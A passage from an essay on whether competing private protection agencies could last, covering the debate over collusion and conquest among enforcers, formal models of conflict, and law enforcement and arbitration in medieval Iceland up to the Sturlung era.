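Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, accept that collusion takes more organisation than arbitration. They deny that arbitration is as simple as agreeing which side of the road to drive on. Drivers don't care which side it is, but Able and Baker do care who gives way. Suppose one of Able's clients accuses one of Baker's. Each agency can challenge the other, using force if necessary, or back down. This table ranks the outcomes for each agency from 4, the best, to 1, the worst:

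**A confrontation**

| | Baker challenges | Baker backs down |
|---|---|---|
| **Able challenges** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **Able backs down** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

Fighting is the worst outcome for both agencies, so the game has two stable peaceful results, one in which Able always gives way and one in which Baker does. Neither depends on whose client is in the right. If Able's client really was robbed and Able gives way, the agencies avoid a fight but the client gets no justice. Repeated disputes make matters worse at first, because an agency that expects many more has a reason to fight now to establish that the other must yield. Customers will also leave an agency that always yields, which leads towards the concentration Nozick predicted.

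An arbitrator can improve on this by telling the agencies who should back down in each case. If Able loses the verdict and expects Baker to insist, it gets 2 by yielding and 1 by insisting. If Able wins and expects Baker to yield, it gets 4 by insisting and 3 by yielding. Each agency therefore has a reason to follow the verdict, but only while it expects the other to do the same. They could also ignore the arbitrator and return to the pattern where the weaker agency always yields.

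To make verdicts binding, agencies need rules about who belongs to the network, who may arbitrate, which law applies and what happens to a member that disobeys. Cowen and Sutter argue that this is enough organisation to keep out a newcomer. In their example, the members vote not to admit a new agency called Young Guns and not to arbitrate with it. Whenever a Young Guns client has a dispute with a member's client, the members demand that Young Guns back down. Young Guns must then fight constantly or fail its customers.

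Caplan and Stringham's reasoning suggests that Able would make a secret deal with Young Guns to avoid a fight. Cowen and Sutter think Able has good reasons to refuse. The network can expel it, and can guard against secret deals by threatening to stop hiring any arbitrator who works with outsiders. The other members can also help Able if there is a fight. And if Able gives in to the newcomer, its customers may leave for a tougher member. In an ordinary price cartel, a member that breaks the agreement gains customers, but Able may lose them, so the second table above does not describe its situation.

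The network could be subtler and offer Young Guns an arbitrator who slightly favours the members, so that each verdict is better for Young Guns than a fight but worse than a fair hearing. It could also control which laws its members offer. Suppose one agency lets its clients use drugs, and two thirds of the members can vote to expel it. Friedman expected opponents of drugs to have to outbid the users, but in Cowen and Sutter's version they only have to threaten the users' agency with expulsion.

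Cowen and Sutter are less confident that the network could fix prices. Members would still be tempted to undercut one another, expulsion is costly, and several might leave at once. They call the later step from a closed network to compulsory taxes more speculative. So their case is strongest on entry, which matters here because the test for a lasting plurality is whether a new agency can open on the same terms as the old ones.

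Their examples show organisations that began with useful rules and then restricted competition. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) formed in the early 1900s to limit violence in American college football. It later restricted what colleges could give their athletes, and in 1952 it approved penalties for colleges that paid players. A rival association didn't stop it. They add that merchant guilds organised boycotts of princes who seized traders' goods, threatened to expel members who broke them, and often went on to restrict entry to their trades. The NCAA, like the credit card associations, operated inside a state, but it shows that a network without weapons can still punish members for competing.

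Cowen and Sutter also think their opponents pay too little attention to the fact that governments exist everywhere. This fact shows that government is a common and stable result, but it shows much less about how governments arose, since conquest would leave the same evidence as collusion.

Cartels can also break up. A Mises Wire article imagines an agency with a tenth of the market that leaves the cartel and cuts its prices. It already has clients, so it is harder to drive out of business than Young Guns. If a second agency declares that it won't fight the first, the others must exclude both, and the cost of exclusion rises with each defection. The article also argues that a cartel of armed firms is a political body whose weaker members risk false accusations, expulsion or violence from the others. The head of a small agency might reasonably prefer ordinary competition. But those who expect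 to win the power struggle would see it as an opportunity, and small agencies might join anyway if the alternative were exclusion.

### Private law with a regulator above it

In *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) agrees with Friedman that renegade agencies would lose customers even without much coordination against them, and with Caplan that the pull towards a single network may be weak. He still thinks Cowen has identified a serious danger, because colluding agencies would gain a great deal and could do everyone else enormous harm. Since the benefits of fully private law are not obviously large, even a small chance of severe collusion is enough to put most people off it.

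Hanson suggests a compromise in which people would choose their own laws, judges and enforcers, while a central government would prevent enforcement agencies from colluding and defend the country against invasion. He considers defence against invasion especially hard to provide privately, and similar to defence against a cartel of agencies. He points out that nobody rejects private schools or hospitals because they might lead to a war of all against all. We assume that something in the background keeps the peace, and he asks people to assume the same when they judge private law.

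Such a government could expand beyond these two tasks, though Hanson thinks it might not if the public regarded them as its only legitimate functions. He adds that if public opinion always comes to favour broader government, fully private law is in no better position, because customers who want government could get it from their agencies.

In practice, the regulator would have to tell good boycotts from bad ones. American courts treat some group boycotts among direct competitors as illegal in themselves, but agencies would also use boycotts to discipline a member that ignored verdicts. The regulator would therefore have to decide whether the network had excluded Young Guns for cheating or for competing, which would often mean retrying the underlying disputes. It would also need more force than any likely alliance of agencies. Hanson's scheme might work well, but peace under it would depend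 a good deal on the threat of state force.

### How much a lead in fighting is worth

Collusion requires agencies that would rather share power than fight over it, while conquest becomes likely when one of them can win without unacceptable losses. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer studies when armed rivals can coexist under anarchy, which he defines as a situation where the parties can take and hold resources and no higher authority regulates them. His examples include struggles between states, gang warfare in Chicago under Prohibition, and male elephant seals fighting over females. He insists that anarchy differs from chaos because the rivals may settle into a stable pattern.

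In his model each side divides its effort between producing things and fighting to take or keep them. A formula called a contest success function turns fighting effort into results. If the two sides commit forces F₁ and F₂, side 1 wins this share of whatever they are fighting over:

F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

The exponent m measures the decisiveness of force, or how strongly an advantage in fighting resources turns into victory. When m is 1, a side with 60% of the forces gets 60% of the prize. It gets more than 60% when m is higher and less when m is lower. Skaperdas (2005) suggests in *Anarchy* that m was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War than for medieval feudal levies, and that such differences affect how large political units become.

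A simplified example shows why m matters over time. Suppose each side fights with a fixed fraction of what it holds, and the result of each round determines what it holds in the next. The ratio of the two sides' strengths, r, then becomes rᵐ after each round. If the sides start at 60:40, r is 1.5. With m = 3, it rises to about 3.4 after one round and about 38 after two. With m = 0.5, it falls to about 1.22 and then about 1.11.

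| | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60:40 | 60:40 | 60:40 |
| After one round | 55:45 | 60:40 | 77:23 |
| After two rounds | 53:47 | 60:40 | 97:3 |

If m is below 1, the sides drift back towards equality, but if it is above 1, any lead grows until one side has nearly everything. Starting almost equal does surprisingly little to prevent this. With m = 3, a leader who starts with 51% has 53% after one round, then 59%, 75% and 96%. A leader who starts with 60% gets that far only two rounds sooner.

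In Hirshleifer's model, rivals can change how much they fight, as real ones can. He concludes that anarchy lasts only if the returns to extra fighting diminish strongly enough (m is low enough) and everyone's income stays above what they need to survive. Otherwise it breaks down, perhaps into a hierarchy or into what he calls "amorphy", where nobody holds on to anything for long. The second condition means that evenly matched rivals may still not last, if fighting leaves one of them too poor to continue.

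A poorer side can partly make up for its weakness by devoting a larger share of its resources to the fight. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* work through a version in which two nations with equal fighting skill compete for an outside prize worth 100, and each nation's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Each does best to spend 25, whether it owns 30 or 1,000, so each wins half the time and gains 25 on average. If one nation owns only 10, it spends everything, the richer nation spends about 22, and the poorer one wins about 32% of the time. The paradox therefore protects a weaker agency that has enough resources to match its rival's spending in a given dispute. It gives less protection to a very small agency, or to one fighting for its survival instead of a single prize.

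How each side is organised also matters. Hirshleifer treats each side as a single decision-maker, and in his model the balance between fighting and production collapses suddenly once decisiveness passes a threshold above 1. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, assumes that each side is a group whose members would rather let others do the fighting. He finds that the balance can then survive even when force is highly decisive, although it becomes easier to upset. If he is right, loosely organised groups such as clans may coexist where disciplined ones would not. Friedman's agencies would pay their fighters and could order them into battle, so they would presumably be closer to Hirshleifer's case.

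### Peace on the stronger side's terms

These models allow for peace, and Skaperdas explains why armed rivals usually prefer to settle. War destroys part of what they are fighting over, and its uncertain outcome is a large risk, which most people dislike. The winner may also end up with a poor mix of resources, such as plenty of land and nobody to farm it.

Suppose the stronger of two agencies has a 60% chance of winning everything, worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of that. It can expect 48 from fighting, and its rival can expect 32. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger agency between 48 and 68 is better for both, which supports Friedman's prediction that Tannahelp and Dawn would talk before they fought. Decisiveness (m) affects the terms they agree on. If the strengths are still 60:40 but m is 3, the stronger agency has a 77% chance of victory and will refuse any offer below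 about 62.

Power can therefore gather in one agency without a battle. Each settlement gives the leader a little more to spend on arms, which improves its terms next time. A weaker agency that sees this coming has a reason to fight early, while it still has some chance of winning, so the prospect of heavy losses no longer guarantees peace. The losses expected from a war mostly affect whether rivals fight, while the decisiveness of force affects what the stronger one gets whether they fight or not.

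The agency with the best service also might not be the strongest. In Skaperdas's basic model, two countries divide their resources between "guns" and "butter". The more productive country gives up more butter for each gun, so it buys fewer guns. If it is four times as productive as its neighbour and m is 1, it buys half as many guns and ends up with a third of the total butter. He gives the repeated conquest of settled societies by Central Asian peoples as an example, but warns that richer countries are sometimes stronger, and that more general versions of the model allow for this. In the same way, an agency that is good at recovering televisions could lose to one that is good only at fighting.

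### Lasting competition that wastes its gains

Competition can also last a long time without helping the clients. *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) models a population of peasants and bandits. Each peasant divides his effort between growing food and guarding it, and people switch between farming and banditry until both leave them equally well off. In the simplest version, a peasant does best by spending half his effort on guarding, which lets him keep half his crop. Among 100 people there are then 50 peasants and 50 bandits, and the peasants produce 25 units of food. If all 100 people farmed full time, they would produce 100 units.

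Protection takes fewer resources when people organise it together. A single ruler, whom Konrad and Skaperdas call Leviathan, can hire guards against the bandits and demand tribute. He also needs an elite corps to watch the guards and run the administration. Suppose this corps has 10 people and Leviathan can extract no more from a peasant than a bandit could. With one of the protection technologies in the paper, he hires 18 guards, the other 72 people farm, and banditry disappears. Output rises from 25 to 36, but Leviathan keeps the whole gain of 11, so each peasant is only as well off as he was among the bandits.

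Peasants may be worse off under Leviathan than under anarchy if the ruler is better than bandits at taking their crops. In a second example, each peasant spends two thirds of his effort trying to keep his crop from the ruler. Total output is 27, slightly more than under anarchy, but a peasant's income falls from 0.25 to about 0.15.

Leviathan's profits attract rivals. In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, anyone can become a lord, and each lord hires warriors to defend his peasants and take other lords' peasants. New lords keep arriving until lords earn little more than farmers. By then, so many potential farmers are warriors, guards and courtiers that nearly all of the extra 11 units are gone, and total output is about what it was under anarchy. The loss is worse when force is more decisive, because lords hire more warriors and fewer guards, and fewer people farm. When every lord does this, none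 gains territory.

In this result, several lords coexist indefinitely, and nothing in the model suggests that one of them will win. Of the first section's four outcomes, this is a territorial division rather than a cartel or a conquest. Anyone who looked only at the number of lords might mistake it for a success.

Competition lowers prices in ordinary markets, but rival lords don't win peasants over with lower tribute. Konrad and Skaperdas argue that peasants can't rely on a lord's promise of low tribute unless they are strong enough to hold him to it. Once they are in his territory, he can take whatever his soldiers can seize.

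Peasants could instead defend themselves as a self-governing village, and they would be better off doing so if there were no lords. But each villager is tempted to leave defence to his neighbours, so villages stay small, and a small village next to a large lord spends so much on defence that its people would be better off under him. Konrad and Skaperdas tried a number of examples and found none where self-governing villages survived next to lords, but they don't prove that this always happens.

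The model in Papazyan's *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (2025) gives another reason to doubt Friedman's hope that thousands of agencies would be safer than three. In the model, many rivals use power to win conflicts over resources and pass it down to their successors. Closely matched rivals push one another to keep up, which can preserve equality in a small society, but those who fall far behind get discouraged and invest less. Once the population is large enough, equality always becomes unstable, and power ends up with one or a few. However, Papazyan's rivals have no clients who could walk away from a leader that became too strong.

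Konrad and Skaperdas leave out exit too. They assume peasants can't leave the land, which they think fits most of history from the invention of farming until about two centuries ago. Thompson lets people flee from one ruler to another and finds that rivalry makes them better off. Much of the disagreement therefore stems from different assumptions about whether clients can leave, and that depends partly on the enforcers. In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, the warriors whom lords hire to keep rivals out also stop peasants from leaving.

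## How law was enforced in medieval Iceland

Between about 930 and 1262, Icelandic chieftains competed for the same farmers and could call on armed men, and no king or police force had authority over them. Farmers could leave their chieftains, unlike the peasants in Konrad and Skaperdas's model, who cannot leave their lords. Iceland is therefore the closest case in this debate to a direct test of Friedman's theory, although it differs from the theory in some important ways.

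### One law and thirty-nine chieftaincies

Settlers, mostly from Norway, began arriving in Iceland around 870. By about 930 they had set up a General Assembly, the Althing, which met for two weeks every June. Its Law Council made law for the whole island. The only public official, the Lawspeaker, recited the law and answered questions about it, but he had no power to enforce it.

Private people enforced the law, and they usually needed help from a chieftain, or *goði* (plural *goðar*). A goði owned a chieftaincy, or *goðorð*, which consisted of a group of followers and legal powers such as a vote in the Law Council and the right to name judges. He could sell it, give it away, leave it to his heirs or share it. Kerekes and Williamson report in *Discovering Law* that from about 965 there were 39 chieftaincies, three for each of the 13 local assemblies. A farmer could follow any chieftain in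 his own quarter of the country who would accept him, so two neighbours might have different protectors. Farmer and chieftain renewed their bond each year.

Friedman wrote in his 1979 article that these institutions "might almost have been invented by a mad economist" to find out how far markets could replace government. In his account, chieftains sold a service, and a dissatisfied customer could switch to another chieftain. But once the number of chieftaincies was fixed, a newcomer had to buy, inherit or share an existing one, much as a taxi driver in some cities has to buy one of a limited number of licences.

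The chieftains also had no separate laws to offer. Friedman's agencies would negotiate over which legal code to use, whereas Iceland had many enforcers but one legislature and one system of courts. Icelanders nearly lost that unity in 999 or 1000, when Christians and pagans at the Althing declared themselves under separate laws. Both sides agreed to let the Lawspeaker, Thorgeir, decide, although he was a pagan. He warned that without a compromise, fighting would lay the country waste, then ruled that everyone must be baptised but could go on eating horse meat and exposing unwanted infants. The story comes from a chronicle written about 125 years later, but it suggests at least that Icelanders believed their peace depended on having one law. This fits Zdybel's claim that many enforcers can work under one court, but it does not support Friedman's hope that agencies could live peacefully with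 several codes.

### A killing, step by step

*Adjudication of Disputes in the Icelandic Commonwealth* (Gogłoza, 2020) reconstructs court procedure from *Grágás*, the surviving Icelandic law books from this period. Suppose a farmer called Ketil kills his neighbour Thord.

Ketil must protect the body from birds and animals. Within twelve hours he must go to the first house where he will be safe from Thord's relatives and tell an adult there what he has done and where the body is. He can then still plead self-defence in court, but if he keeps quiet, he is a murderer and loses that right.

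The right to prosecute belongs to Thord's adult son. If Thord has no adult son, it passes to his father, then his brothers, then other male relatives. If there are none, Thord's chieftain may take up the case, and after him any free man. Women and boys under sixteen could not prosecute a killing in their own names. Jenny Jochens finds this rule in both manuscripts of *Grágás*.

At least a month before the Althing, Thord's son summons Ketil at his home, or as near to it as he can safely get. He brings two witnesses and states the offence and the penalty. At the Althing he repeats the charge in public. Ketil cannot attend because the law bars killers from the assembly, so somebody else has to conduct his defence. Nine householders from the neighbourhood say whether they think he is guilty. Then 36 judges, whom the chieftains have picked from among their followers, decide the case. If no more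 than five judges dissent, the verdict stands. Otherwise the case can go to the Fifth Court, a higher court that decides by simple majority.

The law fixed the sentence in advance, so the judges did not choose it. For a killing it was normally outlawry, the loss of the law's protection. Anyone could kill a full outlaw without liability, and anyone who helped him risked prosecution. According to translated extracts in Canadian Mysteries' *Laws of Early Iceland, Grágás* (1980), his captors had to kill him within a bowshot of where they caught him, and cover the corpse well away from farmland and from any stream that ran towards a house. A milder sentence, lesser outlawry, required the offender to leave Iceland for three years.

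Thord's son now has to enforce the judgment himself. Both sides therefore had good reasons to settle earlier. A victim's son might prefer cattle to a dangerous manhunt, and a killer would usually rather pay than live as an outlaw. They could agree on compensation directly or ask arbitrators to set it. Friedman describes killing in Iceland as a civil offence that led to a fine. This fairly describes how many cases ended, but killers paid the fine to avoid outlawry, and a killer who refused to pay still faced outlawry. The killer's relatives also owed money to the victim's relatives, brother to brother and father to father, which gave them a reason to restrain him beforehand.

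### Selling a claim to a stronger man

If Thord's son is poor and Ketil has powerful friends, the son can transfer his claim to someone else with a handshake in front of two witnesses. The new owner takes over the case as his own and may keep the compensation as his reward. If the new owner neglects the case through his own fault, he risks three years' exile. Gogłoza agrees with Friedman that transfers left almost nobody completely defenceless, but adds that the stronger party nearly always dictated the terms, and that some people in the sagas give up their claims under threat of violence.

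Help with a lawsuit could be expensive. In a case retold in Jesse Byock's *Viking Age Iceland* (2023), a farmer called Thorolf wants redress from the chieftain Arnkel, who has killed two of his slaves. Thorolf turns to a rival chieftain, Snorri, who brings the case after Thorolf gives him a forest, "the greatest treasure in the region". In the extract from Canadian Mysteries' *Law in "Egil's Saga"* (2000), the penalty for killing a man's slaves is lesser outlawry, unless the killer pays compensation before the third sunrise, and two such sentences count as full outlawry. If the same rule applied to Arnkel, the lawsuit Snorri took on in return for the forest might also have ruined his rival.

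Byock argues that advocates tended to calm quarrels by taking them over from the people who were angry. That is plausible when the advocate has no quarrel of his own. Snorri had one, so when Thorolf transferred his case to him, a dispute about two slaves became a contest between chieftains.

The feud law that Friedman describes also needs bystanders who will stop a fight. Iceland had plenty, partly because followers of different chieftains lived side by side. A householder might be friends with one chieftain and have a relative who followed another. If the two chieftains quarrelled, he could not help either without betraying someone, so he had a strong reason to make peace. The right to switch chieftains without moving may therefore have helped to keep the peace in a way that Friedman's theory doesn't emphasise, by preventing the country from dividing neatly into hostile districts.

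*Njáls saga* has an example of how such people thought. Men who are prosecuting the killers of Njál and his family ask Snorri for support in case of a fight at the Althing. He promises that if they are losing, they can retreat to his men. If they are winning, he will stop the fight once they have killed as many people as they can afford to pay compensation for without being exiled or losing their chieftaincies. The prosecution fails on a technicality, the fight breaks out, and Snorri's men help to end it.

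Having to pay compensation limited the killing here, but a richer group could have afforded to kill more people. Snorri was also far from impartial, since he had decided in advance which side to protect.

Friedman argues that the law could restrain even powerful men, because one who defied a verdict would have to defend himself indefinitely. Every person he killed would create another claim against him, and his helpers could become outlaws too. This is a good argument when one strong man faces a united community, but it is less convincing when the offender is a chieftain and half the community is on his side.

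### Why chieftains preferred arbitration

*The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland*, by the historian Jón Viðar Sigurðsson, follows disputes from start to finish in five sagas about early Iceland and a group of sagas about the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. He finds that many people prepared lawsuits but that courts decided fewer cases. Chieftains used lawsuits to put pressure on opponents. A chieftain who won in court might be unable to enforce the judgment against an equally powerful rival, and almost all major disputes ended in arbitration.

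The quarrel between the chieftains Einar Thorgilsson and Sturla of Hvamm shows what could go wrong in court. It began around 1157, when Einar accused one of Sturla's in-laws of fathering his sister's child. The man denied it and carried a hot iron to prove his innocence. The ordeal cleared him, and the bishop fined Einar for the accusation. Einar later discovered that he had been right and that Sturla had known. Both men went to court, and each won a sentence of three years' exile against the other. Each then seized the other's property, and the next year Einar looted and burned Sturla's farm. Several settlements failed before Sturla won a battle in 1171. Friends of both men then persuaded them to let the two most powerful chieftains in Iceland decide the matter, and Einar and Sturla were reconciled in 1172.

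The parties began an arbitration by shaking hands on a promise to let named people decide, and each side usually chose the same number of arbitrators. Arbitrators didn't have to follow the courts' rules of evidence. They compared the damage each side had suffered and set a fine for the difference. If there were only two arbitrators and they disagreed, they could draw lots. Arbitrators could not impose outlawry or take away a man's land or chieftaincy unless the parties had agreed to this beforehand. The extracts from *Laws of Early Iceland, Grágás* on Canadian Mysteries include a rule like this about outlawry. A chieftain could therefore go to arbitration knowing the worst that might happen to him, which must have made it easier to accept.

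These settlements were private but had legal force, so *Dispute Resolution in the Sagas* (1984) warns against sorting cases simply by whether they ended in court.

Chieftains sat in about three quarters of the arbitrated cases that Sigurðsson studied, churchmen in about a quarter, and ordinary householders in about a fifth. These shares overlap because the groups sometimes sat together. The parties wanted arbitrators at least as powerful as themselves, since defying such people insulted them and could make them enemies. Most of the arbitrators were friends or relatives of the chieftains involved. The need for an award that both sides could accept without losing face restrained them, as did the knowledge that others might judge their own disputes next time.

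This is good evidence for part of Friedman's argument. Armed rivals with no state above them repeatedly chose arbitration over war, partly because they expected to deal with one another again. But Friedman imagines independent arbitrators who depend on a reputation for fairness, while in Iceland the protectors mostly judged one another's cases. Cowen fears a network of agencies that controls both force and arbitration, and the Icelandic chieftains already had much of that control. Sigurðsson concludes that running the settlement process gave them great power over the householders.

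Sigurðsson's findings also apply mainly to disputes important enough for a saga. Byock and the legal historian William Ian Miller treat arbitration as one of several ways to end a quarrel. Sigurðsson thinks they underestimate it because they have not always followed each case to its end. He may be right about chieftains' disputes, but we can't tell from the sagas how most minor disputes, such as those over stray sheep, were settled.

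### An award of 240 cows

In about 1180 Sturla had another dispute, this time with Páll Sölvason. Páll's wife tried to gouge out one of Sturla's eyes, missed, and wounded him in the face. After mediation, Páll granted Sturla self-judgment, the right to set his own compensation. A man given this honour was expected to ask for a small sum. Sturla asked for 240 hundreds, the value of 240 cows. By Geloso and Leeson's estimates in *Are Anarcho-Capitalists Insane?*, a cow cost roughly what a man earned in a year, so Sturla was demanding about 240 years' wages.

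Páll refused and asked for help from Jón Loptsson, the most powerful chieftain in Iceland. Jón took up his case and forced Sturla to lower his demand. Jón then offered to foster Sturla's son, the future historian Snorri Sturluson. He also invited Sturla to a church feast at his estate and gave him presents. The final award was 30 hundreds, an eighth of the original claim.

This could reasonably be called law. Sturla had broken a well-known custom of moderation, and Jón's award brought him back towards it. Jón still set a substantial fine for Sturla's injury, and the presents and fostering let Sturla give way with his honour intact. This care suggests that Jón wanted to do more than show his strength.

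But Jón was hardly a neutral judge, since he entered the dispute as Páll's protector. No rule set the figure of 30, and nothing suggests that Sturla could have appealed it. Without Jón's support, Páll might have had to pay far more or fight. Custom probably explains why 30 seemed reasonable and 240 did not, but Sturla accepted 30 because of Jón's power. In the most serious disputes, then, peace among the chieftains could depend on one of them being stronger than the others. This differs from Friedman's picture, in which two evenly matched firms arbitrate because neither can afford a war.

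### Who could choose a chieftain

Gogłoza objects to the picture of Iceland as a market largely because so few farmers had full rights, about 4,560 in a population near 60,000. To qualify, a farmer needed a debt-free cow, or property of equal value, for every member of his household.

Most of the 60,000 were women, children or other members of somebody's household. If about a quarter of the population were adult men, the 4,560 made up roughly 30% of them. A man could choose a chieftain if he owned a farm, or rented one and kept his own dairy herd, which was a lower threshold than the one for full political rights. So more than 4,560 farmers could choose, although the poorest had little to offer a chieftain.

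Most other people followed their householder's chieftain. Labourers and servants had to belong to a household, and made their arrangements for the year during a few days in late May. They mostly worked for food and lodging. A servant could change chieftains by finding a new master, but that also meant moving house. Someone who was able to work but had no household risked full outlawry. People could drive him out of the district, castrate him or kill him without liability.

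Historians differ on how free the tenant farmers were. Orri Vésteinsson estimates that there were 2,500 leased farms in the twelfth century and thinks their tenants were "not politically free in anything but the most technical sense". Sigurðsson puts tenants at no more than a quarter of farmers even in the thirteenth century, and considers them fairly independent. The disagreement matters a good deal for the theory because, if Vésteinsson is right and most of those tenants were among the 4,560 farmers, perhaps only 2,000 or so of the 4,560 could really threaten to leave.

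Slaves had no choice. Slavery of captives and their descendants had probably died out by the mid-eleventh century, but debt slavery lasted throughout the period. An adult who could not support his disabled parents had to sell himself to a relative who could.

Gogłoza's criticism is compatible with competition among the chieftains, who needed followers and tried hard to attract them with gifts, feasts and promises of help. But around a tenth of farmers were noticeably richer and more influential than the rest, and a chieftain would have cared most about keeping them. A servant could benefit from this competition only if his master thought his case was worth a chieftain's time.

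### How well Icelanders lived

Ordinary Icelanders may still have done no worse than people who lived under kings. Geloso and Leeson test this by comparing heights, wages and population growth across medieval Europe. Height is a useful sign of poverty because badly fed children grow up shorter. In one set of skeletal measurements, adults averaged between 172 and 175 cm in Iceland, 170 to 172 cm in Norway and 173 to 176 cm in Sweden.

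To estimate wages, they start with Friedman's figure for what a woman earned by making cloth in about 1200. They raise it to reflect newer research on how fast weavers worked, then apply the English gap between men's and women's pay. The result is about 48 grams of silver a year for an Icelandic man, compared with 311 grams for an English farm worker in the 1260s. But many things were much cheaper in Iceland. The table shows how much of each good a year's wage would buy if the worker spent it on nothing else. The middle column assumes that an English worker lost between a quarter and a half of his income to his lord.

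| | England, before dues | England, after dues | Iceland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef (lb) | 996 | 498–747 | 739 |
| Wool (lb) | 111 | 56–83 | 142 |
| Butter (lb) | 269 | 135–202 | 106 |
| Cheese (lb) | 520 | 260–390 | 106 |
| Tallow (lb) | 220 | 110–165 | 106 |
| Dried fish | 320 | 160–240 | 319 |

After paying dues, the Icelander could buy more wool and fish, and usually more beef, than the English worker, but less butter, cheese and tallow. Geloso and Leeson conclude that living standards under medieval governments "do not seem to have been higher" than in Iceland.

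Geloso and Leeson acknowledge that the evidence is thin. The tallest Icelandic average comes from six skeletons, dated between the twelfth and sixteenth centuries. Some of those people may have lived long after the Norwegian king took over, so their heights are weak evidence about life under the chieftains. Nobody knows the social rank of the people in the samples. The wage comparison depends heavily on the deduction for English dues, which Geloso and Leeson take from estimates of what peasants owed out of their farm output. They deduct nothing for the rent that Icelandic tenants paid to their landlords. Before any deductions, the English worker could buy about the same amount of fish and more of everything else except wool.

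The population figures are mostly "little more than educated guesses", according to a scholar quoted by Geloso and Leeson. By these estimates, Iceland's population grew from 30,000 in 925 to 70,000 in 1100, though much of that growth could have come from people settling an empty island. Over the next century, Iceland's population did not grow, while that of the British Isles rose by 40% and that of Germany by 50%. Geloso and Leeson suggest that Iceland was too remote to benefit from Europe's expanding trade.

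Together, the figures make it unlikely that private enforcement left Icelanders much poorer than their neighbours. They are too rough to show a moderate difference in either direction, and they cannot separate the effects of the legal system from those of fish, sheep, climate and distance.

### How far to trust the sagas

Much of the detail about how Icelandic law worked in practice comes from sagas, prose narratives about Icelandic families and their quarrels. The family sagas, such as *Njáls saga*, mostly describe the tenth and early eleventh centuries, but Icelanders did not write many sagas until the early thirteenth century. Dialogue such as Snorri's promise about the fight is therefore almost certainly invented, at least in its wording. It is better evidence of what a thirteenth-century audience found believable than of what anyone said at the Althing two or more centuries earlier.

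The contemporary sagas were written soon after the twelfth- and thirteenth-century events they describe. Gogłoza reports that most scholars accept the bulk of what they recount but doubt that their compilers were impartial. The stories of Sturla's quarrels come from this group, so they deserve more trust than the story of Thorolf's forest. But many of these sagas cover a time when the assemblies were already in decline and powerful chieftains openly ignored the law, so they may be a poor guide to how the courts had worked in calmer times.

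*Narrating Law and Laws of Narration in Medieval Scandinavia* treats the sagas as indispensable for understanding legal culture, but finds that their writers also used legal stories to criticise injustice or to offer models of good conduct. The writers also preferred dramatic disputes, and would seldom have written about a case that two farmers settled amicably. The sagas therefore probably exaggerate how often Icelanders fought and how often they needed a great chieftain to stop them.

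The law books are also uncertain evidence for the earlier period. The two main manuscripts of *Grágás* date from about 1260 to 1280, when Iceland was coming, or had already come, under the Norwegian king's rule. McSweeney (2014), in *Law and Fiction in Medieval Iceland*, argues that their compilers selected and arranged older laws to present the earlier period as a time of freedom and equality, as a criticism of their own society. His later article, *Fiction in the Code*, suggests that one of the manuscripts may be more an elegy for a lost world of free and equal householders than a guide to the law. Gogłoza likewise warns that some rules may be proposals for reform, or petitions to the new king. The oldest surviving piece of Icelandic law, from about 1150 to 1175, deals only with land.

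These doubts affect some claims more than others. The transfer of claims, private enforcement and arbitration by chieftains all appear in both the law books and the sagas, and a nostalgic lawyer had no obvious reason to invent them. Nostalgia also wouldn't explain the harsh rules about servants, debtors and vagrants, which don't flatter the old order. According to Gogłoza, scholars' doubts about *Grágás* mostly concern the constitution and possibly the status of free householders. Friedman's comparison with a market depends on those parts of the law, especially the farmer's right to change chieftains. Sigurðsson accepts that householders had this right and that chieftains worried about losing them, but no surviving source records how many farmers switched.

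## Why power in Iceland passed to a few families and then to a king

In the last decades of the twelfth century, individual chieftains gained control of whole districts, so a farmer who wanted to change chieftains had to look much further for another. By 1220 a few families controlled most of Iceland. They then fought one another for a generation, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted the king of Norway as their ruler. Iceland supports Nozick's prediction if competition among the chieftains caused this concentration of power, but if something from outside caused it, Friedman can still argue that the system would otherwise have lasted.

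### From many chieftains to one king

The first important change was the tithe, which the Althing introduced in 1096 or 1097. Farmers above a certain level of wealth had to pay 1% of the value of their property each year, according to Antonsson's *History*, a survey of medieval Iceland. One quarter went to the bishop, one to the poor, one to the upkeep of churches and one to priests. Churches stood on private farms, and the farms' owners collected the shares for churches and priests. Many chieftains also became priests. *From Charismatic Power to State Power* (Sverrir Jakobsson, 2016) cites a list from 1143 in which almost half the chieftains were priests.

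Regional lordships appeared in the north in the 1180s, when a young chieftain called Kolbein Tumason became "lord of Skagafjörður". In 1190 Gudmund Thorvaldsson, who had just gained control of two chieftaincies in neighbouring Eyjafjörður, abolished the district's spring assembly, where local disputes went to court, saying he wanted to prevent fighting there. In the same year the Norwegian archbishop, who had authority over the Icelandic Church, forbade priests to hold chieftaincies. Two leading families in the west chose the Church. Their choice made room for the young sons of Sturla of Hvamm, the chieftain who had demanded 240 cows from Páll Sölvason. Within about a decade of their father's death, the sons had a regional lordship. Historians call the ensuing civil war the Age of the Sturlungs, after this family.

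One of the sons was Snorri Sturluson, the boy Jón Loptsson had offered to foster. In 1218 Snorri went to Norway, where the most powerful nobleman was planning an expedition against Iceland. Snorri talked him out of it by promising to settle matters as the king's representative, and became a royal vassal. Jakobsson thinks Snorri mainly wanted to increase his own power. In the 1230s Snorri's nephew, Sturla Sighvatsson, offered to pacify Iceland for King Hákon and planned to rule the whole country as the king's official. He died in 1238 in a battle against two other chieftains. One of them, Gizur Thorvaldsson, was also a retainer of the king, and in 1241 his men killed Snorri, who had left Norway against Hákon's orders.

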